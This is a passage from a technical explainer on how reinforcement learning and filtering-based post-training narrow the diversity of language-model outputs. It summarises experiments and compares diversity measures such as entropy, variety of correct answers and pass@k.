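After k rounds, the factor is (1 − 1/M)^k, which approaches zero, so one of the two answers must eventually disappear. Because the expected share never changes, C survives with probability 0.21 and B with probability 0.79. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

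| Correct samples kept per prompt, M | Chance that C is missing after one round | Rounds until the expected diversity halves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 2.3% | 11 |
| 64 | Almost zero | 44 |

A pipeline that keeps one answer per prompt has M = 1, so an exact fit would lose either B or C in the first round. Real models do not fit every prompt exactly, and many prompts share the same solution methods, so the loss is usually slower than in the table. Reward-weighted regression has the same problem, because when B and C have equal weights, their proportions still depend on chance. Drawing every round's samples from π0 prevents the errors from accumulating, and mixing in samples from earlier rounds slows the accumulation. Best-of-n without training avoids the problem because every answer comes from the original model.

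The policy gradient amplifies these chance differences. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy policy with GRPO, starting from equal probabilities for all the correct answers, and it still collapsed onto one of them at random. A rare answer also seldom appears in a group. Once C's probability has fallen to 2%, only 15% of groups of eight contain it.

### What experiments have found

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) is an early comparison of supervised training, best-of-16 and PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized Reddit posts. Among 16 summaries of the same post, PPO's were much less varied than the supervised model's in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. The paper does not report the diversity of best-of-16 summaries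 of the same post. Across different posts, best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more varied, in wording and meaning.

They also found that a larger KL coefficient β reduced both performance and the variety of summaries for the same post. The drop in variety conflicts with the tilted distribution, in which a larger β should bring the policy closer to the supervised model. The runs may not have been close to their optimum.

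Later work shows that the reinforcement learning stage is not always where most diversity disappears. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured differences in meaning among 16 answers per prompt at each stage of training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

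| Model line | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The supervised data for the Think models came from two other models, so the large first drop in diversity is not evidence of how training on a model's own samples affects diversity. RL-Zero kept its diversity but was far less accurate, solving 49% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

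The most direct comparison of filtering with policy gradients is in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* by Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 grade-school math problems, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or rejection sampling fine-tuning. Both methods drew eight answers per problem and trained for 187 steps, with three random seeds. Rejection sampling kept only the shortest correct answer to each problem.

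| | GRPO | Rejection sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy per token | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Variety of wording among correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

The filtered model kept more diversity, but its pass@1 ended 0.8 to 1.9 points below the starting model's, while GRPO's rose by about 5 points. The experiment therefore does not show which method loses more diversity for the same gain. The results also differ from those of Xiong and colleagues, whose RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO.

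The clearest evidence of lost coverage with almost no gain in accuracy comes from a single long training run. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 20 passes over the data. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

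Chen and colleagues explain that most later updates go to problems the model can already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256. The estimate is rough, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% produces exactly one success in eight about 7% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%. But as they predicted, training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

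Lost diversity may eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) report that accuracy dropped abruptly late in training with GRPO and two related algorithms. Adding a fixed KL penalty to GRPO did not prevent the drop. They attribute the drop to the loss of distinct solution strategies. Their remedy prompts the model with different methods for each problem and balances how fast it learns them. This improved benchmark scores by up to 13.4 percentage points, but another language model supplied the descriptions of the methods, so some of the gain may come from that model.

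None of these experiments holds KL from the starting model equal, and only two come close to holding reward equal:

| Comparison | Reward equal? | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training and PPO, Kirk and colleagues | No | Supervised training |
| Olmo 3 model lines, Karouzos and colleagues | No | RL-Zero |
| GRPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning, Rath and colleagues | No | Rejection sampling fine-tuning |
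| "1 or 2" with and without MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues | Nearly | With MARA |
| 5 and 20 passes of one run, Chen and colleagues | Nearly | 5 passes |

The two nearly equal comparisons show that training can lose diversity without gaining reward. They do not rank the four methods.

### What to measure

Three common measures of diversity are entropy, the variety of correct answers, and pass@k. The example shows how they can give conflicting results. In the table, the checker is perfect and variety is the chance that two random correct answers differ.

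| Policy | Success rate | Entropy, in nats | Variety of correct answers | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Full refit to B and C | 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Gradient steps, stopped at 99% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Entropy takes little compute to measure during training, and a sudden drop is a useful warning. But entropy also counts wrong answers as diversity. The full refit cuts it by almost half only by removing A and D. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the narrowing of correct ones by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct answers, compared with 38% on a programming benchmark. Entropy per token can also stay high when a model expresses one idea in many ways.

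Counting distinct correct answers is closer to what most developers want, but it requires a definition of "distinct". In the Olmo 3 models, for example, variety of wording stayed the same or increased while variety of meaning fell. The count also rises with the number of correct samples, so a more accurate model can look more diverse. Comparing the same number of correct answers per prompt avoids this. Answer length can also affect measured diversity, so Rath and colleagues checked their result by cutting all solutions to the same number of words.

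For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on the success rate, so it is the same for a policy that always answers B and one that mixes B and C. Across many prompts, pass@k can reveal lost diversity, because a method that is redundant on one problem may be the only one that works on another. If training removes that method, pass@k falls on the second problem. MaxRL and GRPO could therefore differ much more in pass@k than in pass@1. Pass@k mostly reflects accuracy when k is small, and it can approach 100% for every model when k is large.

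A comparison of these methods should include the starting model. On the hardest mathematics problems that Rath and colleagues tested, GRPO beat rejection sampling fine-tuning at pass@1, but neither improved significantly on the starting model.
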